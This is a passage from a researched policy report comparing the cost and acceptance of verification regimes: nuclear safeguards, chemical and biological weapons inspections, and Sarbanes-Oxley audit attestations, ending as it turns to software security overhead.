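Japan accepted the burden anyway. The plant was worth a great deal to the Japanese government, which has no nuclear weapons and wants other countries to trust it with large amounts of plutonium. In June 2026, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) called Japan a "model state" for safeguards and cited the Rokkasho laboratory as an example. The electricity companies behind the project can also pass costs on to customers. A private firm with competitors and no government backing might have given up on the project much sooner.

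### Designing safeguards in from the start

The IAEA's answer to the problems at Rokkasho and earlier plants is "safeguards by design", in which designers plan for inspection from the first drawings. Ehinger and Johnson note that a state previously did not have to tell the agency about a new plant until six months before it started operating. By then the plant was complete, so any equipment for inspectors had to be added afterwards. At Tokai, early retrofits were either unusable or inadequate.

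IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* lists the problems that considering safeguards during design should avoid: expensive retrofits and redesigns, interference with construction and operation, and the risk that a late design change will cause problems with the plant's licence. This approach is voluntary and adds no new requirements. The guide is written for designers and operators, who have to choose the layout of pipes and cells long before inspections begin.

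The savings depend on how early designers learn what safeguards require. Adding a viewing port or a cable route to a drawing costs little. Once fuel has contaminated a cell, people cannot easily enter it, so the same change may require remote equipment or a long shutdown. Johnson and Ehinger recommend permanent calibration equipment, which would cost more at the start but make every later calibration easier to reproduce.

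Rokkasho also shows that telling the verifier early is enough only if the verifier knows what it wants before the operator signs its construction contracts. Japan has since applied the approach at a plant that makes fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium, where instruments take measurements without an inspector present and send the data off-site. If the instruments work as intended, the operator will host fewer inspections and the agency will get data between them.

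### Who accepted wider access?

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. Comprehensive safeguards had focused on what states declared, so in 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. They must also let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

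By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026. Most of these countries have little or no nuclear industry, so for them the protocol involves only some paperwork and perhaps an occasional visit. Their acceptance of extra checking is therefore weak evidence about what a country with a large industry would tolerate.

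Accepting the protocol can also reduce some of the burden on operators, because once the agency concludes that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, it can often make fewer routine inspections at less sensitive plants. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency has drawn that conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others. An operator in one of the 75 may therefore give inspectors access to more places but spend less time with them.

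Some states without an Additional Protocol may have no objection to it but treat it as a low priority. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, reproduces an IAEA table for 2024 that lists 45 states with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. Fourteen of them were still using an old form of agreement for states with very little nuclear material.

Brazil is a clearer case of refusal. Its 2008 defence strategy rejected additions to the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, which is an objection to unequal obligations. Brazil also points out that it already has a joint inspection agency with Argentina. Secrecy is another reason. In 2004 Brazil used panels to hide its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from IAEA inspectors, saying it had to protect its own technology. The two sides settled on a procedure that let inspectors check the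 flow of material while parts of the machines stayed hidden.

Egypt's main objection also concerns inequality. It has refused to take on further obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT. Neither more money for cameras or staff nor more efficient inspections would change that position.

The treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under safeguards, but lets the five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which plants to offer. In 2024, the agency applied safeguards at only ten selected facilities across all five. This unequal treatment would remain even if inspections cost nothing, though it could also make a state less willing to bear their cost.

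Iran has twice accepted the protocol and later stopped applying it. It applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, and provisionally from 2016 under a deal that lifted sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. It stopped again in 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions. By then Iran had lost much of what it received for accepting inspections, though the inspections themselves had not become more expensive.

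### Two breakdowns that overhead does not explain

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1992. The IAEA's measurements soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, which North Korea described as military. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the treaty, but suspended that decision in June. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for energy supplies.

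That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 again announced its withdrawal, blaming a hostile United States and accusing the IAEA of serving American interests. The agency's board declared North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the United Nations Security Council. Neither North Korea nor the board cited the cost of inspection. The first crisis began because independent measurements had worked. A state with something to hide may leave when an inspection is about to expose it, even if the inspection is cheap. The agency still lists being ready to return to North Korea among its main challenges for 2026 and 2027.

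War interrupted inspections in Iran twice. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran refused to let inspectors into the damaged facilities but still allowed access to undamaged ones, the IAEA (2026) reported in March. In February 2026, the agency stopped all its verification in the field. Grossi attributed the halt to "the military conflict" in a statement that June (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power plant the week before his statement.

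Iran and its critics disagree about why the other sites remain closed. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Iran's complaint about American threats to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also wants assurances that nobody will disclose or exploit confidential information about its programme, and it objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for such information. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and argued that no technical reason prevented the agency from returning.

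Both sides describe a dispute about security and trust. If Iran fears that inspection reports will help an enemy choose targets, then exposure is a real drawback of being verifiable, and cheaper equipment can't reduce it. The agency has offered to discuss inspection methods that take Iran's security concerns into account, as long as they comply with its safeguards agreement. Critics suspect that Iran is using those concerns to conceal what happened to its uranium, and the agency can't settle the question without access.

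The inspections that continue cover the less dangerous material. The reactor at Bushehr uses Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, well below the 90% typical of weapons. Iran's last known stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is a short technical step from that level. Under its guidelines, the agency should check such material every month, but it has been unable to do so since June 2025.

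## Why did industry accept inspections for chemical weapons and resist them for biological weapons?

Ordinary private factories can make chemical and biological weapons, so inspectors have to enter plants that make ink, pesticides or vaccines. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors into chemical plants, and the main American chemical industry association supported it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added them, but American drug companies raised objections and the United States rejected the protocol.

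### How chemical inspections work

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint ink, but a single chemical step turns it into mustard agent, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. Sarin and other agents with almost no commercial use face the strictest rules.

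For other chemicals, a plant that handles more than a set quantity files a declaration each year, and one that handles larger quantities is generally subject to routine inspection. The table shows the treaty's thresholds and the estimated time American firms need to fill in the forms. The estimates come from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which tested the forms on nine companies before its rules took effect.

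| Type of chemical | Example | Declare above | Inspection possible above | Longest routine inspection | Hours per US declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 96 hours | 11.9 |
| Schedule 3: wide commercial use | Phosphorus trichloride | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 24 hours | 2.5 |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes (30 for some) | 200 tonnes | 24 hours | 5.3 |

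During a routine inspection, the team looks at the equipment, checks production records and may ask for samples. Any member state can also request a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects, declared or not.

Managed access limits what inspectors see. A plant can cover equipment or close off a room if it finds another way to show that it is obeying the treaty. For example, if samples from the middle of a process would contain a secret catalyst, the managers can offer samples of the raw material and the finished product instead. In a challenge inspection, the government and the inspectors negotiate how much access is enough.

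Brock (2000), in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, told Congress how the first seven American companies to be inspected had handled the inspections. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storeroom that inspectors wouldn't enter. Others covered pipe labels and manuals, or kept sensitive information off control-room screens. The companies believed they had protected their secrets, and none reported bad publicity.

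### What the inspections cost

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections. Its members approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The verification budget is about a fifth of what the International Atomic Energy Agency spends on nuclear verification. Members approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India pointed out in its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) that 241 had been the normal number before the pandemic, and urged the organisation to return to it.

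Chemical weapons inspections cost companies little. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in 2025 that 21 American inspections cost companies an average of $11,928 each, including preparation and reporting. The average was $7,218 for 14 inspections in fiscal 2015, according to the bureau's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2016). Hosting an inspection now costs the US government $24,731, about twice what it costs the company.

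The bureau also assumes that each inspection takes a company 577 hours, a figure from mock inspections held before the rules took effect. At the bureau's wage rate of $56.52 an hour, that would cost $32,612, nearly three times what companies report. Either the old figure is too high or companies leave out some of their time. Brock found that the first seven companies reported costs from $6,000 to $107,000, partly because they counted different things. One had stopped production for safety reasons and included the lost business, while two counted only labour and travel.

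The bureau estimates the yearly burden of all declarations and inspections at $893,863, even with 577 hours per inspection. The American chemical industry had sales of over $365 billion in 1997, so the burden is about $2.45 per $1 million of sales. Few plants host inspectors in a given year, so the average is a poor guide to the burden on any one plant, but $12,000 is a minor expense for a plant making hundreds of tonnes of chemicals.

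### Why the chemical industry backed the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90% of American chemical capacity, began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. By then its members no longer made them, so a ban would cost them no sales. They had also learned from public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in the Vietnam War that military work could damage their reputation. The association expected a better treaty if it helped write one than if it left the work to diplomats.

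Industry experts helped to design the inspection procedures, and in 1991 the chemical industry association and its foreign counterparts asked for inspections to cover more plants. The early drafts concentrated on plants that made the most worrying chemicals, and those plants were mainly in Western countries. Random checks on any plant capable of making weapons would spread the burden more evenly between competitors. The US government at first agreed, but it was more worried about secrecy than the companies were, and it narrowed the proposal because the checks would have exposed sensitive military sites.

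Trial inspections gave companies some idea of what to expect. By 1993 countries had held more than 200, seven of them American. The host of the first American trial spent about $10,000 preparing for it. Industry representatives doubted that a real inspection would be so cheap, and the Defense Department had estimated $200,000 to $500,000 for large, complex sites with highly secret work. Companies now report costs close to those of the first American trial.

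The industry would also have lost trade if the United States had stayed outside the treaty. Members had to restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members, a rule that the United States itself had insisted on. In a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, the association's president, Fred Webber, warned that the industry could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales". This was a lobbyist's forecast, but even a much smaller loss could have outweighed the cost of inspections. Losing $200 million of sales a year at a 10% profit margin would reduce annual profit by $20 million, more than 20 times the bureau's current estimate of the whole burden.

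Not every company agreed. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, objected that the association spoke for only 191 companies while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a mock inspection at a rocket propellant plant in which samples taken outside the building revealed classified information. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that managed access would keep inspectors away from this information. The Senate approved the treaty nine days after the hearing.

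### The biological protocol

The structure of the draft protocol came from the chemical treaty. States would declare certain sites, including some that worked on defences against biological weapons or handled listed germs and toxins. Inspectors would make "transparency visits" to randomly selected declared sites, and states could request an investigation if they suspected a violation.

According to Brock, drug companies worried about trade secrets, the cost of visits and harm to their reputation if the public linked them with biological weapons. The chemical industry had raised similar concerns before its own treaty, but biological secrets can be harder to protect. A company's most valuable asset may be a microbe it has bred to produce a drug, and anyone who obtains a few living cells can grow more. Brock warned that a product sample alone might give a competitor an advantage.

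Several governments held practice visits to biological plants during the 1990s. Britain, which supported the protocol, concluded from its visits that managed access could protect commercial secrets. But such visits mainly tested whether an honest host could do this, which is easier to establish than whether inspectors would find a hidden weapons programme.

### Why the United States said no

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft protocol, even with changes (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). His main objection was that it would catch few cheats. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory or plant could do some weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of such sites, perhaps tens of thousands, which changed often. States would declare an almost random selection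 of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

Suppose a state hides a weapons programme at one of 10,000 possible sites. Inspectors who visit 100 of them at random each year would have a 1% chance of visiting the right one in any given year, and they might not recognise what they saw there.

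Mahley's second concern was biodefence, in which the United States had the largest programme of any country at the talks. If states had to declare only some of this work, a cheat could hide weapons research in the rest, but declaring all of it would reveal too much about their defences, including the gaps.

He also argued that managed access would fail to protect commercial secrets. A plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can show why the plant is efficient. To hide such ordinary details, a company would have to cover so much that it might look guilty. A rival could accuse it of making weapons, and the company would have to reveal secrets to clear its name.

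Some of his complaints were about other governments. Certain delegations wanted members to give up their separate export controls, which the United States refused to do, and one wanted to remove the text's references to commercial secrets.

Over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states backed the draft protocol as a basis for agreement in the two days before Mahley spoke, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. Its defenders wanted to leave a cheat with two risky options: declare the site and host visits, or hide it and risk an investigation if another state found out. They didn't expect random visits alone to uncover a weapons programme. The State Department's introduction to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), Mahley's testimony to Congress two weeks before he spoke, quotes James Leonard, a former arms-control ambassador,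 as saying that American security would be "enhanced by the completion of the protocol" despite its flaws.

The talks collapsed that summer, and the convention still has no inspectors. In December 2022 its members set up a working group whose agenda includes verification, and in September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system.

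### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The size of the overhead explains little of the difference in industry's response. Drug companies mentioned the cost of visits, but Brock expected the types of cost to resemble those of chemical inspections, and Mahley's long list of objections does not include costs to companies. Cost was a bigger concern for the inspectorate. Mahley said that regular visits even to the declared biological sites would need a larger organisation, with rarer skills, than any delegation would consider.

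Secrecy better explains the drug industry's position. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* lists the main American drug and biotechnology associations among the chemical treaty's supporters, so they did not object to international inspection in general. But that treaty exempts plants that make unscheduled chemicals by biological processes, while the biological weapons protocol could have brought inspectors into the industry's biological plants.

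The US government's main stated reason for resisting biological inspections was that they would be poor at detecting violations. That is a serious objection, but chemical weapons differ less in this respect than Mahley suggested. He argued that plants making the ingredients of chemical weapons are few and easy to recognise, but the Office of Technology Assessment had warned that a government willing to neglect safety and pollution could make the weapons with standard equipment. Critics had already attacked the chemical treaty for weak detection, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called it unverifiable. General John Shalikashvili, the country's top military officer, disagreed, and the Congressional Record (1996) quotes him calling it "effectively verifiable".

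The benefits of joining differed more clearly. An American chemical company that wanted to keep its export markets had a reason to want the treaty ratified, whereas Mahley named no trade that American companies would lose if their country stayed outside the protocol. The chemical industry first supported a ban years before the United States pressed for the trade restrictions, so the restrictions can't explain that early support. But by 1997 they gave companies a reason to lobby for ratification even if they disliked inspections.

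The evidence therefore suggests that industry resisted biological inspections because it had valuable secrets to protect and little to gain from joining the treaty. Weak detection made inspections even less worthwhile, because a check that seldom catches cheats gives a country little reassurance in return for the information it exposes. This comparison covers only two treaties, so other differences could also have mattered, including the change of US president in 2001. However, Mahley said the United States had been raising the same concerns since the talks began in 1995, under the administration that later won approval for the chemical treaty.

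## What do companies pay for audited accounts, and what do they do to avoid it?

Investors pay more for shares in a company whose accounts they trust, so listed companies have more to gain from outside checks than drug companies expected to gain from biological inspections. The United States has required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. In 2002 Congress added a check on the procedures companies use to produce those accounts, and companies have argued about its cost ever since.

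### What Section 404 requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 404 of the act covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud in its accounts. For example, one employee may approve a payment and another record it, and a manager may compare the books with the bank statement every month.

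Section 404(a) requires a company's managers to assess these controls each year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and give its own opinion. Accountants call this opinion an attestation, a word also used for the unrelated signed statements that computer chips produce.

In an ordinary audit, the auditor checks whether the figures are right, perhaps by writing to a sample of customers to confirm what they owe. For an attestation, the auditor must also test whether the company's own controls on customer debts were well designed and whether staff carried them out. If there is a "material weakness", a flaw that could reasonably let a significant error through, the managers can't call the controls effective.

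Every public company has to do the managers' assessment. Whether it also needs an attestation depends mainly on its public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Since 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has required an attestation from companies with a float of at least $75 million.

### What an attestation costs

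Auditors charge one fee for the ordinary audit and the attestation together, so the cost of the attestation doesn't appear on any bill. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, therefore examines fees at companies that lost their exemption from attestation between 2020 and 2022. In a random sample of 98, total audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay their auditor to start early, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after.

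The 13% is a share of audit fees. For a company with revenue of $100 million, $219,000 would be about 0.2% of revenue.

Companies usually lose the exemption from attestation because they have grown, and growing companies pay more for audits anyway. GAO therefore ran a second analysis that controlled for revenue, using the 96 companies that had revenue. Fees were 19% higher when a company was subject to attestation, so growth alone doesn't explain the increase. GAO acknowledges that the sample is too small to represent all public companies.

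Other estimates are similar or lower. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt more companies, cites one 2017 study that put the increase in audit fees at about $100,000 a year and another that put it at $73,165. In 2019, the SEC itself estimated all the costs of attestation at $210,000 a year.

Audit fees are only part of what companies spend on Section 404 as a whole. A survey covering roughly 2007 and 2008, which GAO cites, drew 1,454 responses and found these average costs:

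| Cost of Section 404 | Average per company |
|---|---|
| Audit fees for Section 404 work | $676,000 |
| Staff time | $434,000 |
| Outside consultants | $208,000 |
| Other | $83,000 |

The total is about $1.4 million, nearly half of it audit fees. These are companies' own figures from the early years of the rule, when many were still paying to set up their controls. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, companies with revenue above $10 billion reported average internal costs of around $1.8 million, less than 0.02% of their revenue.

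### Why small companies pay proportionally more

RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces figures that GAO published in 2006, just after larger companies had begun to comply. They give the median audit fee as a percentage of revenue:

| Company's market value | 2003 | 2004, no internal-control report | 2004, with internal-control report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.64% | 0.79% | 1.14% |
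| $250–500 million | 0.18% | 0.26% | 0.40% |
| Over $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.13% |

Among companies that filed the new reports, the smallest paid $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue and the largest paid 13 cents. But the smallest already paid nine times as much as the largest, relative to revenue, in 2003, before the reports began. If the companies that didn't file are a fair comparison, the new rule added about 35 cents in audit fees per $100 of revenue for the smallest and 6 cents for the largest.

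The gap arises because much of the cost is fixed. Even a small company needs controls over cash, payroll, sales and its year-end accounts, and its auditor has to plan the tests, document them and have a colleague review the work. Suppose an attestation costs $200,000 plus $100 for every $1 million of revenue. A company with revenue of $20 million would pay $202,000, or about 1% of revenue. A company a hundred times larger would pay $400,000, or 0.02%. Large companies also tend to have better control systems, which reduce the testing the auditor has to do.

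Share prices give some independent support. When the SEC postponed the rule, the length of each company's delay depended on when its financial year ended. Zhang (2007), as described by the SEC, found that among companies below the $75 million line, those with longer delays gained 1.3% in market value relative to the others. The median company in this group was worth $22 million, so the gain was about $290,000. Among larger companies, where the median was $509 million, the difference was not statistically significant.

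The cost of starting to comply has probably fallen. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the act created to supervise auditors, issued its first standard for these audits in 2004. In 2007 the board replaced it with a standard that left out procedures the board considered unnecessary, and the SEC gave managers guidance on their part of the work. SEC staff reported in 2011 that compliance costs had fallen significantly since 2007, though some of the saving may have come from experience.

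One study that GAO reviewed estimated that audit fees rose by more than 50% in the first year for companies that entered the regime between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% for companies already in it. GAO's more recent figure for companies entering is 13%. The samples differ, but the drop is large. Companies that now lose their exemption have often had years of practice with the managers' assessment.

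### Staying below $75 million

The SEC's postponements gave companies a reason to keep their float under $75 million, and Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found that some did (*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, 2008). The version published in 2009 reports that these companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders and released more bad news.

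Some of these methods cost a company more than others. Suppose outsiders hold all the shares of a company with a float of $80 million. If the company pays them $6 million in dividends, the shares lose roughly that much value and the float drops to about $74 million, but the company has $6 million less to invest. If the chief executive buys $6 million of shares from outsiders instead, the float falls by the same amount and the business doesn't change. Clustering below the line therefore shows that companies wanted to avoid attestation, but not how much growth they gave up to do so.

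*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared small companies that had to comply with Section 404 to exempt companies of similar size. According to the SEC's summary, complying companies had significantly higher audit costs and lower stock returns, and the study suggests that the costs outweighed the benefits for small companies. The SEC also cites it, among other studies, as evidence that companies cluster just below the size threshold for compliance. This clustering makes comparisons around the threshold harder to interpret, because the companies that try hardest to stay below it may be those for which compliance would have cost most.

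Later studies differ on how long the avoidance lasted. Dharmapala (2022) found modest clustering below $75 million from 2003 to 2009 and virtually none from 2010 to 2015. This is odd because Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010, which should have made it more valuable. Perhaps the 2007 standard had made compliance cheap enough for companies to accept. Holding down a company's float for a year or two, while waiting for another postponement, is also easier than doing it indefinitely.

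Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) studied a longer period, 1992 to 2018, and found companies clustering below three float thresholds. The companies stayed below them mainly by using debt in place of equity. Because the thresholds are based on a company's shares, a company can keep growing through borrowing without crossing a threshold.

### Leaving the stock market

A public company can also avoid the requirement to publish audited accounts by "going private" or "going dark". It goes private when a buyer, such as an investment fund or the company's own managers, buys out the other shareholders. It goes dark when it stops filing reports with the SEC, which it can do if it has few enough registered shareholders. Outsiders may still own and trade its shares after that.

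Engel, Hayes and Wang (2007) found that companies went private more often in the quarters after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed. Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008) found a spike in companies going dark, which means they stopped reporting to the SEC while their shares still traded, and attributed it largely to the act. Many of these companies also had poor prospects or were in financial distress. Their share prices fell sharply when they went dark, perhaps because investors valued the lost information more than the savings on compliance, or because they took the decision as a sign of trouble.

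Few companies went private, which GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006) defined as ending registration with the SEC. It counted 143 in 2001 and 245 in 2004, the latter about 2% of public companies. Even if the act caused the whole increase, it accounted for the departure of fewer than 1% of public companies that year, and GAO thought other market forces had contributed. The companies that left were small by any measure. In GAO's survey and interviews, small companies that had implemented Section 404 generally did not find it harder to raise capital, although only 158 of the 591 companies surveyed replied.

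The decline is larger over a longer period. By the SEC's count, the number of companies filing domestic annual reports fell 15%, from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. The number of listed American companies peaked in 1996, six years before the act, though critics of Section 404 often blame regulation for the decline. Some researchers emphasise mergers, arguing that small companies have found it harder to make a profit alone and larger ones have bought them. Others point to the growth of private investment, which lets a company raise money without listing, or to large funds losing interest in small new listings.

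Regulation may still have contributed to the decline in the number of listed companies. A 2023 study cited by the SEC concludes that mergers and the regulatory changes of the early 2000s both played a major role. But Ewens, Xiao and Xu estimate that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline, and that these costs do more to keep private companies from listing than to make listed companies leave. If so, counting the companies that leave misses most of the avoidance.

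### What investors get in return

Attestation should make accounts more reliable, and one way to test this is to look at restatements, in which companies correct published accounts. GAO reviewed 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. In that sample, 41 of the 56 companies exempt from attestation (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 subject to it (59%).

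This comparison is weak evidence for attestation. Every company in the sample had restated its accounts, so the figures don't show whether exempt companies make more errors. Exempt companies are also usually smaller or younger. With so few companies, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in seven if there were no real difference. Since 93 of the 100 companies mentioned ineffective controls in some form, the gap may also partly reflect how companies worded their announcements.

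The SEC's figures cover many more companies:

| | Float of $700 million or more, subject to attestation | Mid-sized, mostly subject to attestation | Small or low-revenue, exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers reported ineffective controls, 2021–2024 | 5.2% | 15.7% | 41.8% |
| They did so in all four years | 0.4% | 4.2% | 24.9% |
| Company restated accounts for a material error, 2021–2023 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

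Exempt companies are far more likely to report weak controls and to leave them unrepaired for years, yet they restate their accounts only slightly more often than mid-sized companies. Many have little revenue, so they have less to misstate. The restatement row excludes newly listed "emerging growth companies", which are also exempt and had a much higher restatement rate of 14.7%. A single accounting problem at shell companies set up to buy other businesses inflated that rate in 2021, but it was still 7.9% for 2023.

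The SEC created a better test in 2020, when it exempted low-revenue companies from having an auditor attest to their internal controls. McCallen and colleagues (2024), in a working paper that the SEC cites, compared newly exempt companies with those still covered. Far fewer of the newly exempt companies obtained attestations, but the researchers found no significant difference in the weaknesses managers reported or in the quality of the accounts. This is evidence that the companies lost little by dropping the check. However, controls may take years to deteriorate, and auditors are least likely to find something important at companies with little revenue.

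Auditors also miss many problems. Radu and Zanella (2023) studied 106 larger companies, half of which had restated their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at 34% of the companies that restated and had given the other 66% a favourable opinion. These figures could understate the benefit of auditors' tests, because managers who expect a test may repair a weakness before year end, and then nobody reports it.

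More reliable accounts should also lower the cost of capital, the return investors demand. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2009) examined companies that had reported weak controls and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. Their cost of equity fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the time of the opinion. On $100 million of equity, that would be worth about $1.5 million a year, roughly seven times GAO's median increase in audit fees. But these companies had previously reported weak controls, so a company with sound controls would probably gain much less.

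Few exempt companies pay for an attestation by choice. The share was at most about 7% between 2005 and 2011, and the SEC puts it below 6% in 2024. In a survey conducted in 2008 and 2009, corporate insiders said the benefits of attestation outweighed the costs, especially once they had experience with it. The survey question had a low response rate, however, and after 2020 many newly exempt companies dropped the attestation, even though they had already paid to set up their controls and could have kept it for its running cost alone.

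The check may still be worth its cost. A manager who doesn't want an auditor looking for weaknesses may decline an attestation that shareholders would want. Attestations may also raise confidence in the market as a whole, but a company that pays for one gets only a small part of that benefit.

### How the exemptions grew

Congress and the SEC have repeatedly reduced the number of companies that need an attestation, while keeping the managers' assessment:

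| Date | Who acted | Companies exempted |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | SEC | Float under $75 million, through repeated postponements |
| 2010 | Congress (Dodd-Frank Act) | The same companies, permanently |
| 2012 | Congress (JOBS Act) | Most newly listed companies with revenue under $1 billion (now $1.235 billion), for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC | Revenue under $100 million and float under $700 million |
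| May 2026, proposed | SEC | Float under $2 billion, or less than five years of public reporting |

The 2020 change was aimed at businesses such as biotechnology companies, which can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars before they sell anything. One told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. A company with no sales has to pay these costs from the money it has raised for research.

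The 2026 proposal would extend the exemption to much larger companies. The SEC estimates that it would exempt 1,596 more, about 60% of those that still need an attestation, although some are banks that would need one anyway under separate rules. Supporters can point out that the companies staying under the full rules represent 93.5% of the market's total public float. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, argues that this is the wrong measure because disclosure rules apply to each company, not to the market as a whole.

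Georgiev also objects to the five-year condition. It would exempt the turbine maker GE Vernova because the company separated from General Electric too recently, even though it has a float of $144 billion and already obtains attestations. AFREF (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the proposal would harm investors and raise the cost of capital.

The SEC expects the whole package, which also lets companies disclose less, to save them a net $1.9 billion a year. Ending 1,596 attestations would save about $350 million in audit fees, at GAO's median of $219,000 each. The saving in fees could be higher because these companies are larger than those in GAO's sample.

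The proposal is not yet a final rule. The SEC took comments until 20 July 2026, and at the end of October opponents were still urging its chairman, Paul Atkins, to withdraw it.

### Did tolerance fade with the scandal?

The smallest companies objected to the size of the overhead from the beginning. The SEC began postponing their deadline within two years of the act, while the scandals were still fresh, and these companies never had to obtain an attestation. Their exemption therefore can't be explained by the rule losing support as people forgot Enron, although the sequence of exemptions looks like that.

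The case that support has faded is stronger for larger companies. The auditing standard has been the same since 2007, and Protiviti's surveys found that internal costs were roughly flat from 2016 to 2023. Some companies, however, say their costs have risen. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that its audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the oversight board's demands, but the board's officials said their approach had been consistent. Even if such increases are common, the cost is still a tiny share of a large company's revenue, so the increases are unlikely to explain why it has become unacceptable.

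Rising share prices are another reason to change the thresholds. The $75 million and $700 million thresholds have not changed since the early 2000s, so companies can cross them even if their businesses have not grown. A fixed limit on computing power in an AI rule could similarly cover more developers each year. The 2010 exemption left about 40% of reporting companies subject to attestation, and by 2024 the share had risen to about 46%, despite later exemptions. But the proposal would cut it to about 19%, far more than is needed to reverse that increase.

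The SEC's position has also changed. In 2011 its staff found strong evidence that auditors' work on controls made financial reporting more reliable, and recommended against further exemptions. In 2026 the SEC still lists those benefits, but argues that analysts and big investors watch larger companies, which may partly replace the auditor's check. It also concedes that much of the research on costs and benefits dates from the 2000s and may be a poor guide to what would happen now.

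## How much slowdown do software and internet operators accept for security and proof?

A security check inside a program can run millions of times a second, so engineers measure how much it slows the program and use a rule of thumb for how much slowdown people will accept. In *SoK* (2013), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues compared defences against a common type of software flaw and found that those with an overhead above roughly 10% tended not to be widely adopted. Some people in the industry put the limit at 5%.

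Most of these defences protect a computer from attackers without proving anything to outsiders. However, there are unusually exact measurements of how much speed people gave up, or refused to give up, for them. In some web security cases, one party does have to prove something to another.

### Where the 10% rule comes from

Programs written in C and C++ don't automatically check that they stay within the memory reserved for each piece of data. If a program reserves space for 100 characters and accepts 200, the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker can choose those characters so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions.

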